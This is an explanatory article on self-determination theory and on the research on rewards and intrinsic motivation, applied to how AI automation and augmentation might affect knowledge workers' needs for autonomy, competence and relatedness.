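# Self-determination theory and the intrinsic motivation of knowledge workers facing AI automation

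## What self-determination theory says about motivation

Self-determination theory is a theory of human motivation. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed it at the University of Rochester, building on laboratory experiments that Deci published in 1971, and researchers have since applied it in schools, clinics, sports clubs and workplaces. According to the theory, people enjoy an activity, or at least willingly endorse it, when it satisfies three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness.

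The theory bears on whether professionals will still want to do their work if AI can do it. A lawyer or a programmer can keep the same job and salary but lose all interest in the work, or find it more absorbing than before. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, March 2026) mapped 1,192 articles that applied the theory to work, and still listed the effect of AI on workers' needs and motivation as a question for future research.

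### Six kinds of motivation

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, start from the observation that people differ in both how much motivation they have and what kind. Two students can work equally hard at the same homework, one out of curiosity and the other to please a parent. The theory distinguishes six kinds of motivation, and an analyst at a pension fund who writes a quarterly report on the energy market could have any of them.

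| Kind | What moves the person | Why the analyst writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing much; the person has no real intention to act | She couldn't say; she goes through the motions |
| External regulation | Reward or punishment from outside | Her bonus depends on it and her manager checks |
| Introjected regulation | Guilt, anxiety or pride | She would feel like a fraud if she missed a quarter |
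| Identified regulation | The importance of the activity to the person | Pensioners' money depends on sound forecasts, and she cares about that |
| Integrated regulation | Importance that also fits the person's other values and sense of self | Careful, honest forecasting is part of who she takes herself to be |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment in the activity itself | She likes working out why prices moved |

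External, introjected, identified and integrated regulation are all forms of extrinsic motivation, because in each the analyst writes for the sake of something separate from the writing. "Regulation" here means whatever starts the behaviour and keeps it going. Amotivation is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic. Ryan and Deci trace it to not valuing an activity, not feeling able to do it, or not believing that it will produce the desired result. An analyst could be excellent at her job and still become amotivated if she came to think that nobody reads the report.

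In introjected regulation, the pressure comes from inside the person, so to others it looks like commitment. An analyst in this state may well work long hours, but she writes to keep feeling worthy. *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) describes introjection as a rule that the person has taken in but never accepted as her own. Gagné and Deci's example of identified regulation is a nurse bathing patients. The task isn't interesting, but a nurse who cares about the patients' comfort does it fairly willingly. If the same care also runs through the rest of her life and her idea of herself, the regulation is integrated. It is still extrinsic, because she bathes patients for their comfort rather than out of interest in the task.

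This difference between valuing a task and enjoying it matters a good deal when AI can do the task. If the analyst writes only because pensioners need sound forecasts, she would have little reason to regret software that produced equally sound ones. But if she writes because she likes working out why prices moved, the software takes away the part she enjoys, and better forecasts don't make up for that. Most people have both reasons at once. Ryan and Deci (2020) note in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* that most intentional behaviour has several motives.

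People can also internalise a value or rule that first came from outside, so that their behaviour no longer depends on somebody watching. A new analyst may write her first reports because her manager demands them and, two years later, because she thinks they matter. How fully people internalise a value depends on the three needs. According to Gagné and Deci, people tend to take in the value of an activity when they feel connected to others and capable of doing it, but without a sense of autonomy they get no further than introjection, which means acting out of guilt or for approval. Internalisation has no fixed sequence of steps and can reverse. Ryan and Deci describe someone who has identified with an activity but, under a controlling mentor, slips back into doing it because it is demanded.

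Researchers usually group five of the six kinds of motivation as either autonomous or controlled. Autonomous motivation comprises identified regulation, integrated regulation and intrinsic motivation, while controlled motivation comprises external and introjected regulation. Amotivation belongs to neither group. *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains* (Deci and Ryan, 2008) treats the distinction between autonomous and controlled motivation as the key one in the theory. It differs from the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation because identified and integrated regulation are extrinsic but autonomous. Ryan and Deci (2022) describe autonomous action as done with a full sense of volition and endorsement, and controlled action as a response to pressure from a reward, a threat or one's own ego.

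So an analyst who stops enjoying her report may still be autonomously motivated, and her work may not suffer much. In the meta-analytic results that Gagné and colleagues cite, intrinsic motivation explains nearly every work outcome better than any other kind of motivation does. The exception is performance, which identified regulation explains better.

### The three needs

*Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) uses "need" more narrowly than everyday speech, in which people say they need a phone or a holiday. In the paper, a need is like a nutrient: people must have the experience to do well, and its frustration makes them worse off. It must also be part of evolved human nature, distinct from the other needs, and universal. Because needs are universal, an analyst who says she doesn't much care about autonomy should still suffer from its frustration about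 as much as anybody else.

**Autonomy** is the experience of volition and willingness. A person has it when she endorses her own actions, thoughts and feelings, which is different from being independent. In their 2020 review, Ryan and Deci point out that someone with only one course open to her can still feel autonomous if she accepts its value or takes an interest in it, while a choice among options she doesn't want may not make her feel more autonomous. The analyst can therefore be autonomous while following a fixed template in a team under a manager.

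A person can act intentionally without acting autonomously. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, imagine someone who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. She doesn't act autonomously until she grasps the suggestion as her own solution. An analyst who lets an AI system's wording stand because she doesn't dare overrule it would be in much the same position, even if she works alone and nobody told her to use the system.

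**Competence** is the feeling of effectiveness and mastery that comes from using and extending one's skills. This feeling may not match actual skill, so a mediocre analyst may feel highly skilled, while a very good one may feel useless beside a faster colleague or a machine. Feeling competent is also not enough to keep an activity enjoyable. Gagné and Deci report that praise raises intrinsic motivation when people feel responsible for having done well, and Ryan and Deci add, more generally, that people must feel autonomous as well as competent. If that is right, praising an analyst for a report she believes the software wrote should do little for her intrinsic motivation.

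**Relatedness** is the experience of warmth, bonding and care, of being connected to other people and mattering to them. Contact alone doesn't provide it. An analyst who works from home but has two colleagues who rely on her and whom she trusts may feel more of it than one who sits in meetings all day and suspects that nobody there would notice her absence. Vansteenkiste and colleagues stress that relatedness is reciprocal and suggest it may have a giving side and a receiving side.

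The list of needs is open to additions, and researchers have proposed novelty and morality among others. Another candidate, beneficence, is the feeling of having a good effect on other people, which is relevant to professional work. Martela and Ryan had shown that this feeling adds to well-being beyond the effect of the three needs. In 2020 they tested the other half of the definition of a need, which is that frustrating it contributes to ill-being. The feeling of having a *bad* effect on others was associated with ill-being, but it did not predict ill-being beyond what frustration of autonomy, competence and relatedness already predicted. They concluded that beneficence may enhance well-being without being a need. This distinction may not matter to an analyst who misses being useful to pensioners.

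### Need frustration

Researchers used to treat each need as a single scale from unmet to met. During the 2010s they began to measure frustration separately, reasoning that actively threatening a need is worse than leaving it unmet. An analyst whose reports never stretch her has an unmet need for competence. If her manager circulates a weekly ranking in which software beats her, and she feels helpless as a result, the ranking has frustrated that need. People feel pressure and inner conflict when their need for autonomy is frustrated, as when someone pushes them in a direction they don't want to go, and they feel excluded and lonely when their need for relatedness is frustrated.

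Vansteenkiste and colleagues explain that need frustration implies a lack of need satisfaction, but a lack of satisfaction doesn't imply frustration. Measuring the two separately has proved useful. In early studies of athletes, frustration predicted burnout and other signs of ill-being beyond what low satisfaction predicted. Olafsen and Marescaux (2026) describe a similar split in research on employees, where need satisfaction is associated with better motivation and wellness, and active undermining of the needs with diminished well-being and engagement. They also mention a third state, need dissatisfaction, and Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) likewise report new measures that distinguish frustration from needs merely going unfulfilled. Low scores for competence satisfaction among people who use AI would therefore not be enough to show that AI harms them, since they might just be bored.

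### Informative and controlling events

Whether a deadline, a bonus or new software frustrates a need depends partly on how the person interprets it. Deci and Ryan call this interpretation the event's functional significance. An event is controlling when the person feels it as pressure towards a particular outcome, and informative when she takes it as useful feedback on how she is doing, without pressure. An event can also convey that she is bound to fail, which is likely to cause amotivation. A dashboard that shows the analyst how accurate her last ten forecasts were is informative if she uses it to learn where she goes wrong, but controlling if she believes her manager is watching it for a reason to replace her.

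Still, these meanings follow a pattern. In the experiments that Deci and Ryan reviewed in 1987, rewards, threats, deadlines, surveillance and evaluation tended to reduce people's later interest in an activity, while a choice of what to work on tended to increase it. Even a favourable evaluation could reduce interest if people knew beforehand that they would be evaluated. Praise could increase or reduce interest, depending on whether people heard it as confirmation of their ability or as an attempt to steer them.

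The best known of these results is the undermining effect, in which people can lose intrinsic motivation for an enjoyable activity when somebody attaches a reward or other control to it. The effect has limits that matter for paid work. According to the meta-analysis of 128 experiments that Gagné and Deci summarise, unexpected rewards don't reduce intrinsic motivation, and neither do rewards that don't depend on doing a specific task, which may include a salary.

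Rules are not always controlling. Writing about classrooms in 2020, Ryan and Deci distinguish control from structure, which they define as clear expectations, consistent rules and informative feedback. Structure helps people feel competent, and teachers can provide it while respecting autonomy by giving reasons and taking students' point of view seriously. If the same holds in offices, employers could set exact rules on analysts' use of AI without making them feel controlled. This would depend largely on whether employers explain the rules and listen to objections.

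### How psychologists measure motivation and needs

Psychologists infer intrinsic motivation from what people do when nothing is required of them, or from what people report about themselves, because no one can observe it directly.

The free-choice measure, as Ryan and Deci describe it, uses behaviour to assess intrinsic motivation. Participants work on a task under different conditions, such as with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them they don't have to continue and leaves them alone in the room with the task and various other things to do. The measure is the time they then spend on the task. The reasoning is that people who return to it with no reward or approval to gain must want to do it.

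Studies that measure intrinsic motivation by self-report usually use the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022). Participants rate statements such as "This activity was fun to do" from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). Researchers reverse-score negative statements by subtracting the answer from 8, then average the scores on each subscale. The full version has 45 statements in seven subscales, but only one, interest/enjoyment, measures intrinsic motivation. The others measure perceived competence, effort, pressure, perceived choice, usefulness and relatedness. A study that finds AI raises perceived competence or usefulness therefore does not show that participants enjoyed the task more.

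Self-reports of intrinsic motivation agree only loosely with free-choice behaviour. The documentation of the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* reports a correlation of around 0.4, so one accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in the other. In 1991, Ryan, Koestner and Deci found one reason for the gap. Participants whose egos were at stake kept working on the task when they were free to stop, but they did so under a kind of inner pressure, and their persistence was unrelated to how much enjoyment they reported. The researchers concluded that one can be confident of intrinsic motivation only where free-choice behaviour and reported interest correlate. That standard is hard to meet in an office, where people seldom have an hour when they don't have to work.

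Workplace studies mostly use two other types of questionnaire. In one, people rate possible reasons for doing their work, such as getting a raise, avoiding guilt, finding it important or finding it interesting. Answers for neighbouring kinds of motivation correlate most strongly, which is the main evidence that the kinds lie on a continuum from controlled to autonomous. Researchers have studied integrated regulation less because it has proved hard to distinguish from the other kinds.

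The other sort of questionnaire measures the needs. In *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*, Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021) adapted a general questionnaire to working life and tested it on three Norwegian samples and one English sample. The adapted version has six parts, one for the satisfaction and one for the frustration of each need.

These instruments are long, and Gagné and colleagues discuss two shortcuts. Asking employees how motivated they are works better than one might expect, since a 2022 study found that the answers correlate with autonomous but not controlled motivation. Asking people how much autonomy or competence they *need* works badly, because they report needing more when they feel less satisfied. The answers therefore mix how strong a need is with how far it is unmet.

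Many surveys of working life ask instead about job satisfaction, engagement or meaningful work. Job satisfaction is a judgement on the job as a whole. In Porter and Lawler's 1968 model, it is the sum of what people get from the work itself and from pay and promotion, so an analyst with a dull report and a large salary can score well. Engagement is roughly energy and absorption in one's work. Motivation helps to produce it, and Gagné and colleagues count it among the outcomes of need satisfaction, along with job satisfaction and burnout. Meaningful work is closest to identified regulation, since a person who finds her work meaningful thinks it important, though she may still dread doing it. Vansteenkiste and colleagues regard a sense of meaning, like self-esteem, as a result of satisfied needs and not as a need itself. All three measures can serve as indirect evidence about intrinsic motivation.

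### Automation, augmentation and exposure

Knowledge workers, such as analysts, programmers, lawyers and scientists, are people whose jobs consist mainly of producing or applying specialised knowledge. Automation means that AI performs a task from start to finish with little or no human involvement, such as gathering a quarter's energy prices, writing a report on them and sending it to a fund's trustees. Augmentation means that AI helps with a task for which a person keeps the main responsibility, such as by checking an analyst's figures or drafting a paragraph that she then rewrites.

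The terms "automation" and "augmentation" apply more naturally to tasks than to whole jobs. AI may automate an analyst's data cleaning while augmenting her forecasting. The boundary between the two also blurs in practice. An analyst who approves drafts she barely reads remains formally responsible for them, though AI is doing nearly all of the task.

AI exposure is the degree to which current or near-term AI could perform a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it. The energy report may be highly exposed while the pension fund still forbids the software. A high exposure score also does not show whether AI would automate the report or augment it, or whether the analyst would be sorry or relieved.

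## Evidence for the theory before generative AI

Self-determination theory implies that an analyst will miss a task she no longer does to the extent that it satisfied her needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Researchers gathered most of the evidence for the theory before offices began using generative AI. Much of that evidence comes from experiments with puzzles, drawings and small prizes, which can establish causes but involve tasks very unlike professional work. The rest comes mainly from surveys of employees, which cover real jobs but provide much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

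### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Behaviourists dominated psychology when Edward Deci began his doctoral research. They explained behaviour by outside rewards and punishments, so they expected people to do more of an activity while they were paid for it and to drift back to their old level once the payment stopped. Deci thought people might end up doing less than they had before being paid. As Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) explain in *Beyond Reinforcement*, he was building on the psychologist Richard de Charms's idea that people want to feel they are the origin of their own actions. Someone who solves puzzles out of interest and is then paid for it may come to see the money as their reason for doing it.

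Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported three experiments. In the first, 24 participants came to three sessions on different days and arranged blocks to match shapes in pictures. Each session included an eight-minute free-choice period, when participants could read magazines instead, and a hidden observer timed how long they kept working on the puzzles. In the second session, one group received $1 for every puzzle solved. In the third, Deci told this group that there was no money left to pay them. From the first session to the third, the paid group's free-choice time on the puzzles fell relative to the unpaid group's, but the difference was only marginally significant.

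Deci ran the second experiment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines on separate schedules. After four weeks of ordinary work, one team was paid 50 cents a headline for three weeks. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the other team hardly improved once the payments ended and showed a trend towards more absences. This experiment is the closest of the three to professional work, but its result is also the easiest to explain in other ways. With only one team in each condition, a quarrel or an exam timetable could have produced the same result. Writing headlines quickly is also doubtful evidence of enjoying the work.

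The third experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money. The experimenter told participants that they had done very well or, if they had failed a puzzle, that it was hard and they had been making good progress. The praised participants' interest held up over the sessions, while the unpraised group's declined.

Richard Ryan, the theory's co-founder, and his colleagues call the findings of these experiments "relatively shaky" and doubt that a leading journal would publish them today. The samples were tiny, the groups differed before the experiment began, and participants left alone halfway through a session may have felt that they still had to perform. Calder (1975) raised methodological problems early on in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, but Deci had already improved the design by then. In experiments he published in 1972, he assigned people at random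 to different conditions and measured their free choice once, after the session. Payment for each solved puzzle again reduced the time people chose to spend on the task, but payment just for turning up did not. Praise raised interest among men but, unexpectedly, not among women.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a more convincing study, run at a nursery school, in 1973. They watched children during free play and selected the 51 who were keenest to draw with felt-tip pens. The children were then asked to draw pictures. Some were promised a "Good Player" award beforehand, some got the same award as a surprise, and some got nothing. When the pens were back in the classroom one to two weeks later, children who had been promised the award spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received no award and 18% for those who had received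 it as a surprise. Since the surprised children got the same award, the difference seems to come from having drawn in order to get it.

*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports that other researchers have repeated this result with preschool and primary-school children, using different tasks and rewards. The effect also extends beyond drawing. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that toddlers of about 20 months, who readily help adults, helped less often after an experimenter had rewarded them with a toy. Toddlers who had received thanks or no response kept helping. In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues gave adults in a brain scanner a stopwatch game that most people enjoy. Participants who had been promised money for playing later chose to play less than those who had received a comparable sum unexpectedly. In a second session without money, the participants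 who had been promised money also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to reward. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) reported a related effect among donors, which Holzmeister and colleagues replicated in 2024.

### The dispute over rewards

By the early 1990s popular writers had turned such findings into a general warning against rewards. Alfie Kohn, a former schoolteacher, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* and in a book that incentives for better performance were bound to fail. But in 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta pooled about 100 experiments and found that rewards in general did not reduce intrinsic motivation, and that praise increased it.

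Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended this result against Ryan, Deci, Lepper and Kohn. They accepted one negative effect. When people expect a tangible reward regardless of how well they do, they later spend slightly less free time on the task, though they like it as much as other people do. They argued that a teacher could avoid even this by rewarding pupils for finishing the work or reaching a standard.

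Lepper and two colleagues objected that the average effect of all rewards was meaningless. They had a point, because some rewards raise interest and others lower it, so the average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. But Cameron and Pierce replied that textbooks, newspapers and writers such as Kohn were making general claims about the effect of rewards, and that teachers were avoiding rewards as a result. That was a fair answer to Kohn, though Ryan, Deci and Lepper said they had never held that all rewards do harm.

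Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 experiments and sorted them by what people had to do to get the reward. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A *d* of −0.40 roughly means that the average rewarded person later spent less free time on the task than about two-thirds of the unrewarded group.

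| Reward | 1994 analysis | 1999 analysis, effect on free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible and unexpected | No harm | No reliable effect |
| Promised for working on the task, however well | Slight harm to free choice, none to liking | −0.40 |
| Promised for completing the task | No harm | −0.36 |
| Promised for reaching a standard | No harm | −0.28 |
| Praise and positive feedback | Increase | +0.33 |

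The two sides agree about the effects of unexpected rewards and praise, and they agree that promising a reward for taking part does some harm to intrinsic motivation. They disagree about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well. This disagreement matters for office work because commissions and performance bonuses are rewards of this kind.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify experiments. In 1995 Tang and Hall pooled 50 studies and found that rewards for good performance reduced free choice. Cameron and Pierce answered that six of the seven experiments behind this result had rewarded people for doing the task, however well they did it. They counted ten experiments that did reward good performance and found no harm in them. With so few experiments in a category, moving two or three can change the result. According to Ryan and colleagues, the 1999 analysis documented wrong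 numbers and misclassified studies in Cameron and Pierce's earlier work. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that work seriously flawed.

Ryan and colleagues also write that nobody significantly challenged the 1999 findings. This is a generous reading from one side of the dispute, since Cameron, Pierce and Robert Eisenberger responded with two new meta-analyses against the theory. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, rejected the first as invalid, arguing that it confused whether people can control what happens to them with whether they feel that their actions come from themselves. Lepper, whose drawing study did much to establish the undermining effect, joined the exchange to warn of the pitfalls of meta-analysis. More recently, Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*,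 still describe a divided literature, with some studies finding that rewards raise students' motivation and others finding that they undermine it.

The undermining effect is probably real when people are promised tangible rewards for interesting tasks, but it is much smaller for enjoyment than for behaviour. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for working on a task lowered people's self-reported interest by only 0.15 standard deviations, and rewards for completing it by 0.17. These small effects are arguably more relevant than the behavioural ones to whether professionals will still enjoy their work.

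The tasks used in the experiments are another reason for caution. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all the experiments in two large meta-analyses, including the 1999 one, measured persistence in simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, and that many of the experiments involved children. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), published in a journal for pay specialists, argues that Kohn and the business writer Daniel Pink relied on one-sided discussions of the research, and that many managers now wrongly assume the research has proved that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Most employees never do their work unpaid, so they have no unpaid baseline from which their motivation could fall.

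These experiments tested the effects of rewards, and no machine took over the puzzles. The results bear on AI only if Deci is right that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation when they weaken people's sense of autonomy or competence. Payment for solving puzzles reduced motivation while payment for turning up did not, and praise increased it. Both findings support his explanation, but neither shows what happens when the task itself changes.

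### Incentives, enjoyment and performance

An employer might accept some loss of employees' enjoyment if output rose. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examines how enjoyment and incentives together relate to performance. It pools 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with more than 212,000 people.

People with more intrinsic motivation performed better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45 after correction for measurement error. Intrinsic motivation thus accounted for between 4% and 20% of the differences in performance. The relationship held whether or not people received incentives, which counts against the popular view that paying people simply makes them lose interest.

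Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when incentives followed directly from performance than when they were only loosely connected to it. ScienceForWork, a site that summarises research for managers, gives sales commissions and end-of-year bonuses as examples of direct incentives and a base salary as an example of an indirect one. Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

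Most salaried analysts, scientists and lawyers work under fairly indirect incentives, and the quality of their work matters a good deal. On this evidence, their enjoyment of the work should be more useful to employers than that of telephone sales staff, for example. But the correlations don't show that making people enjoy their work would make them better at it, because people also come to enjoy what they are already good at.

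### What surveys of employees have found

Gagné and Deci brought the theory to the study of organisations in 2005, and by 2016 Van den Broeck and colleagues had pooled 99 survey studies of need satisfaction at work. According to Gagné and colleagues' summary of the results, people whose needs are satisfied at work have more autonomous motivation, perform better and report greater well-being.

In 2021 Van den Broeck and colleagues found that autonomous kinds of motivation were associated with better outcomes than controlled kinds or amotivation. External regulation, working for reward or to avoid punishment, had a negligible relationship with performance and a negative one with well-being. Introjected regulation, working out of guilt or pride, was associated with better performance but worse well-being. An employer who looked only at output might therefore not notice the poorer well-being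 of a team motivated by guilt.

In the same analysis, identified regulation explained performance better than intrinsic motivation did. Suppose that software works out why energy prices moved and leaves the analyst to check the result. She may find the checking dull and still do it carefully, because pensioners depend on the forecasts. The fund's figures would look fine, but she would enjoy her work less, and her well-being or willingness to stay might later decline, since intrinsic motivation explains these outcomes better. An employer or researcher who measured only productivity would miss these effects.

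This is a plausible inference, not something the survey researchers observed. They mostly compared different people at one time, whereas the analyst is one person whose enjoyment of the work falls while her sense of its importance stays the same. Identified regulation and intrinsic motivation also correlate strongly, which makes the ranking between them less certain than the finding that both matter. The result does not contradict Cerasoli and colleagues, who compared intrinsic motivation with incentives rather than with a sense of importance.

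Researchers have recently begun to study how several motives combine in one person. According to Gagné and colleagues, employees function best when their autonomous motivation is high relative to their controlled motivation. So an analyst can write both for a bonus and out of interest without much trouble, provided the bonus doesn't become her main reason.

### Can employers change motivation?

Interventions offer better evidence about causes than surveys do, because researchers change the workplace and then observe what happens. In a study published in 1989, Deci and colleagues trained managers to support autonomy. Later researchers mostly trained managers too, though some also trained co-workers. A manager in such a programme might learn to explain the reasons for a request, offer choices and listen to objections.

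Gagné and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Slemp and colleagues, from 2018 and 2024, for the claim that interventions to increase support for psychological needs improve motivation and other outcomes. The 2018 analysis, at least, is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it combined 72 studies that correlated employees' ratings of their leaders' support for autonomy with motivation and other outcomes. It found a strong relationship with autonomous motivation and none with controlled motivation, which fits the theory. But employees who like their work may also rate their managers more favourably, and managers may give more freedom to employees who are already motivated.

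A second gap between this research and the case of AI is that teaching managers to listen does not change an analyst's tasks, whereas AI can. Even a perfectly successful course would show only that better management can improve motivation in an existing job, and a kind manager may be little comfort to someone whose favourite task has been automated. The training might still help with how employers introduce AI software, which partly involves explaining and listening.

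### Weak points

The most serious weakness of the workplace evidence is that employees usually report both their needs and their motivation. Someone who is in a good mood or tends to choose high numbers will score well on both questionnaires, even if one has no effect on the other. Combining a hundred surveys gives a more precise estimate of the correlation, but the correlation is still partly an artefact.

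Cause and effect are hard to separate for the same reason. Researchers often assume that a job's demands and resources affect how well the needs are met, which then affects burnout or engagement. Gagné and colleagues found this to be one of the main uses of the theory at work. A one-off survey can be consistent with this sequence without ruling out the reverse, in which a burnt-out analyst comes to see her job as more controlling than it is. It also can't easily rule out a common cause such as seniority, which tends to bring freedom, skill and trusted colleagues together.

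The three needs also tend to be satisfied or frustrated together, and many researchers combine them into a single score. This may do little harm when they compare good jobs with bad ones, but it could be seriously misleading in studies of AI. If a programmer feels more effective with an AI assistant but stops talking to colleagues, separate scores would show her competence rising and her relatedness falling, while an average of the two might not change.

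The claim that the needs are universal has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people in many cultures do better when their needs are satisfied. Gagné and colleagues accept that researchers have found the needs across cultures, which is an advance on the early experiments, since Deci and his contemporaries studied a fairly homogeneous group of students in the north-eastern United States. In the strong form, frustration of the needs harms people about equally, whatever they say they want. Correlations in many countries don't establish this, because a need could matter on average in every country but hardly matter to some people there. Even within the theory, people differ in what they notice. Some orient towards whatever is interesting or meaningful in a situation, and others towards rewards and punishments. The 2026 review lists such individual differences among the neglected topics.

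The theory also risks circularity, because whether a reward or a comment counts as controlling or informative depends on how people take it. If researchers classify it only after seeing the result, no result could count against the theory. In 1983, Ryan, Mims and Koestner introduced a classification of rewards by what people must do to earn them. This largely avoids the problem, because anyone can apply it before the experiment begins. The evidence on praise was thinner for a long time. Cameron and Pierce pointed out in 1996 that only one or two studies had compared controlling with informative praise, often without a proper control group, and that Tang and Hall had found no significant effect of either. Anyone who applies the distinction to AI also risks circularity, and should say in advance which uses of the software they expect people to find controlling.

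### A large field that has slowed down

The 2026 review by Gagné and colleagues indicates how much of this research exists and where it is thin. They searched six databases, most recently in March 2024, and began with 6,435 articles. They kept the 1,192 that used the theory in a work setting and had appeared in journals above a minimum ranking, and mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. The search ended too early to have included much research on generative AI at work.

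The field grew from about five or six articles a year between 1989 and 2013 to about 70 a year from 2014 to 2019 and 126 a year from 2020 to 2024. Its ideas have changed much less. In the latest period, the reviewers found many new terms, including "technology" and "meaningfulness", but the same general structure as before. They headed this part of their results "more of the same" and referred to recent stagnation in their abstract.

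A map of terms can't show whether a theory is true. Researchers might repeat themselves because the theory works, or because questionnaire studies with familiar scales are easy to publish. But if hundreds of recent articles cover similar questions with similar methods, they support the theory less than hundreds of more varied studies would, and they share the same limitations.

Gagné and colleagues identify several gaps in the research that would affect any attempt to apply the theory to AI. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers rarely studied the needs and the kinds of motivation together, although the theory's main claim is that one affects the other. They have done so more often since 2020. Research on groups remains scarce, so there is little evidence for predicting how a team's motivation would change if software changed how the team divides its work. The reviewers also found no term for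 adaptive performance (how well people adjust when their job changes) among the common terms in the literature.

Combining different kinds of motivation may be the most awkward of these problems. In the review's map, the terms for autonomous and controlled motivation are much larger than those for the separate kinds, even though the 2021 meta-analysis showed that the separate kinds relate differently to performance. A score for autonomous motivation adds together enjoyment of the work and belief in its importance, so an analyst who had stopped enjoying her report but had come to think it mattered more could get the same score as before.

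## The argument that automation threatens motivation, and the replies

Many writers fear that AI will make work less enjoyable even for people who keep their jobs, but they rarely set out the whole argument. In terms of self-determination theory, it has four premises:

1. Knowledge workers satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness partly by doing skilled tasks.
2. AI takes over these tasks or directs how people do them.
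3. Nothing that satisfies the needs equally well replaces the lost tasks.
4. People whose needs are less well satisfied at work enjoy it less.

If all four premises are true, knowledge workers' intrinsic motivation will fall, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Most critics reject either the premise that AI takes away the satisfying tasks or the premise that nothing replaces them.

### Skilled tasks and the three needs

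Skilled tasks most obviously serve the need for competence. An analyst who correctly forecasts a fall in gas prices learns something about her own ability. *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress* proposes that when software takes over tasks employees had mastered, they lose the feedback that showed them they were good at their jobs. They would then feel less in control and begin to doubt the value of their skills. The paper bases this hypothesis on earlier research into how people pursue goals.

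Skilled tasks can also serve the needs for autonomy and relatedness. An analyst who chooses her own methods has some autonomy, and colleagues who rely on her forecasts give her reason to feel that she matters to them.

But people also satisfy their needs at work in ways that software may not affect. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers and found that most were attached to their jobs for reasons other than money, and that nearly a quarter valued work for belonging or company. An analyst who values work for its company might hardly miss making forecasts if she kept her colleagues. Difficulty is also a poor guide to satisfaction, since many tasks that take years to learn are tedious. The argument therefore holds only if AI takes over the skilled tasks that people like.

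### How AI could frustrate or satisfy the needs

AI can now do much of the writing, coding and analysis in professional jobs. It is less clear whether this frustrates people's psychological needs, and researchers using self-determination theory have made opposite predictions.

The marketing scholars Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge argue in *GenAI and the psychology of work* that generative AI can benefit workers but can also frustrate all three needs. They think it differs from earlier technology because it can imitate the thinking, creativity and social skills that people regard as distinctively human. Puntoni, who teaches at Wharton, gave examples of both effects in an interview with the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton.

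| Need | How AI might satisfy it | How AI might frustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | People can run an advanced analysis by asking for it in ordinary language | People wonder what their own skills are still worth |
| Autonomy | People can do things without relying on others | People feel they have to adopt the tools and delegate to them, and lose control of how they work |
| Relatedness | Chatbots offer a kind of companionship and can become part of a team | People feel alienated from a team or company that has introduced AI in a threatening way |

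The threats from automation fit self-determination theory better than some of the benefits do. Doing things without relying on others is independence, which Ryan and Deci distinguish from autonomy. It could also weaken relatedness, since an analyst who no longer needs a statistician's help may see less of the statistician. A chatbot is a doubtful substitute because relatedness includes mattering to someone else.

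*Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), by the same researchers, says that many workers already feel threatened. It cites a survey by Kyndryl, an IT company, in which 45% of chief executives thought that most employees were resistant or openly hostile to generative AI, and a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 85% of leaders but only 51% of workers used it regularly. Neither survey is good evidence about psychological needs. Chief executives may misjudge their employees, and workers may avoid the software because it doesn't help with their tasks or nobody has trained them to use it.

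The article's discussion of screenwriters is more persuasive. Screenwriters build skill and a reputation through years of professional work, and Danny Tolli, a television writer and producer, doubts that any company would let a writer with no credits run a show. If AI does the entry-level work, some of the people whose competence suffers most will be those who never get the chance to develop it, and a survey of established writers would miss them.

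The same article cites an annual survey of senior decision-makers at large American companies. In it, 89% said that generative AI enhances employees' skills, and 71% said that it will cause skills to atrophy and will replace employees for at least some tasks, so at least 60% held both views. Both may well be true, if AI extends some of an employee's skills while others decline from lack of use.

In *The Future of Work Unleashed*, Oesinghaus, Elshan and Sandvik (2024) use self-determination theory to predict that using generative AI makes knowledge workers feel more competent, autonomous and connected to others. They criticize earlier research for studying productivity while overlooking AI's power to motivate its users.

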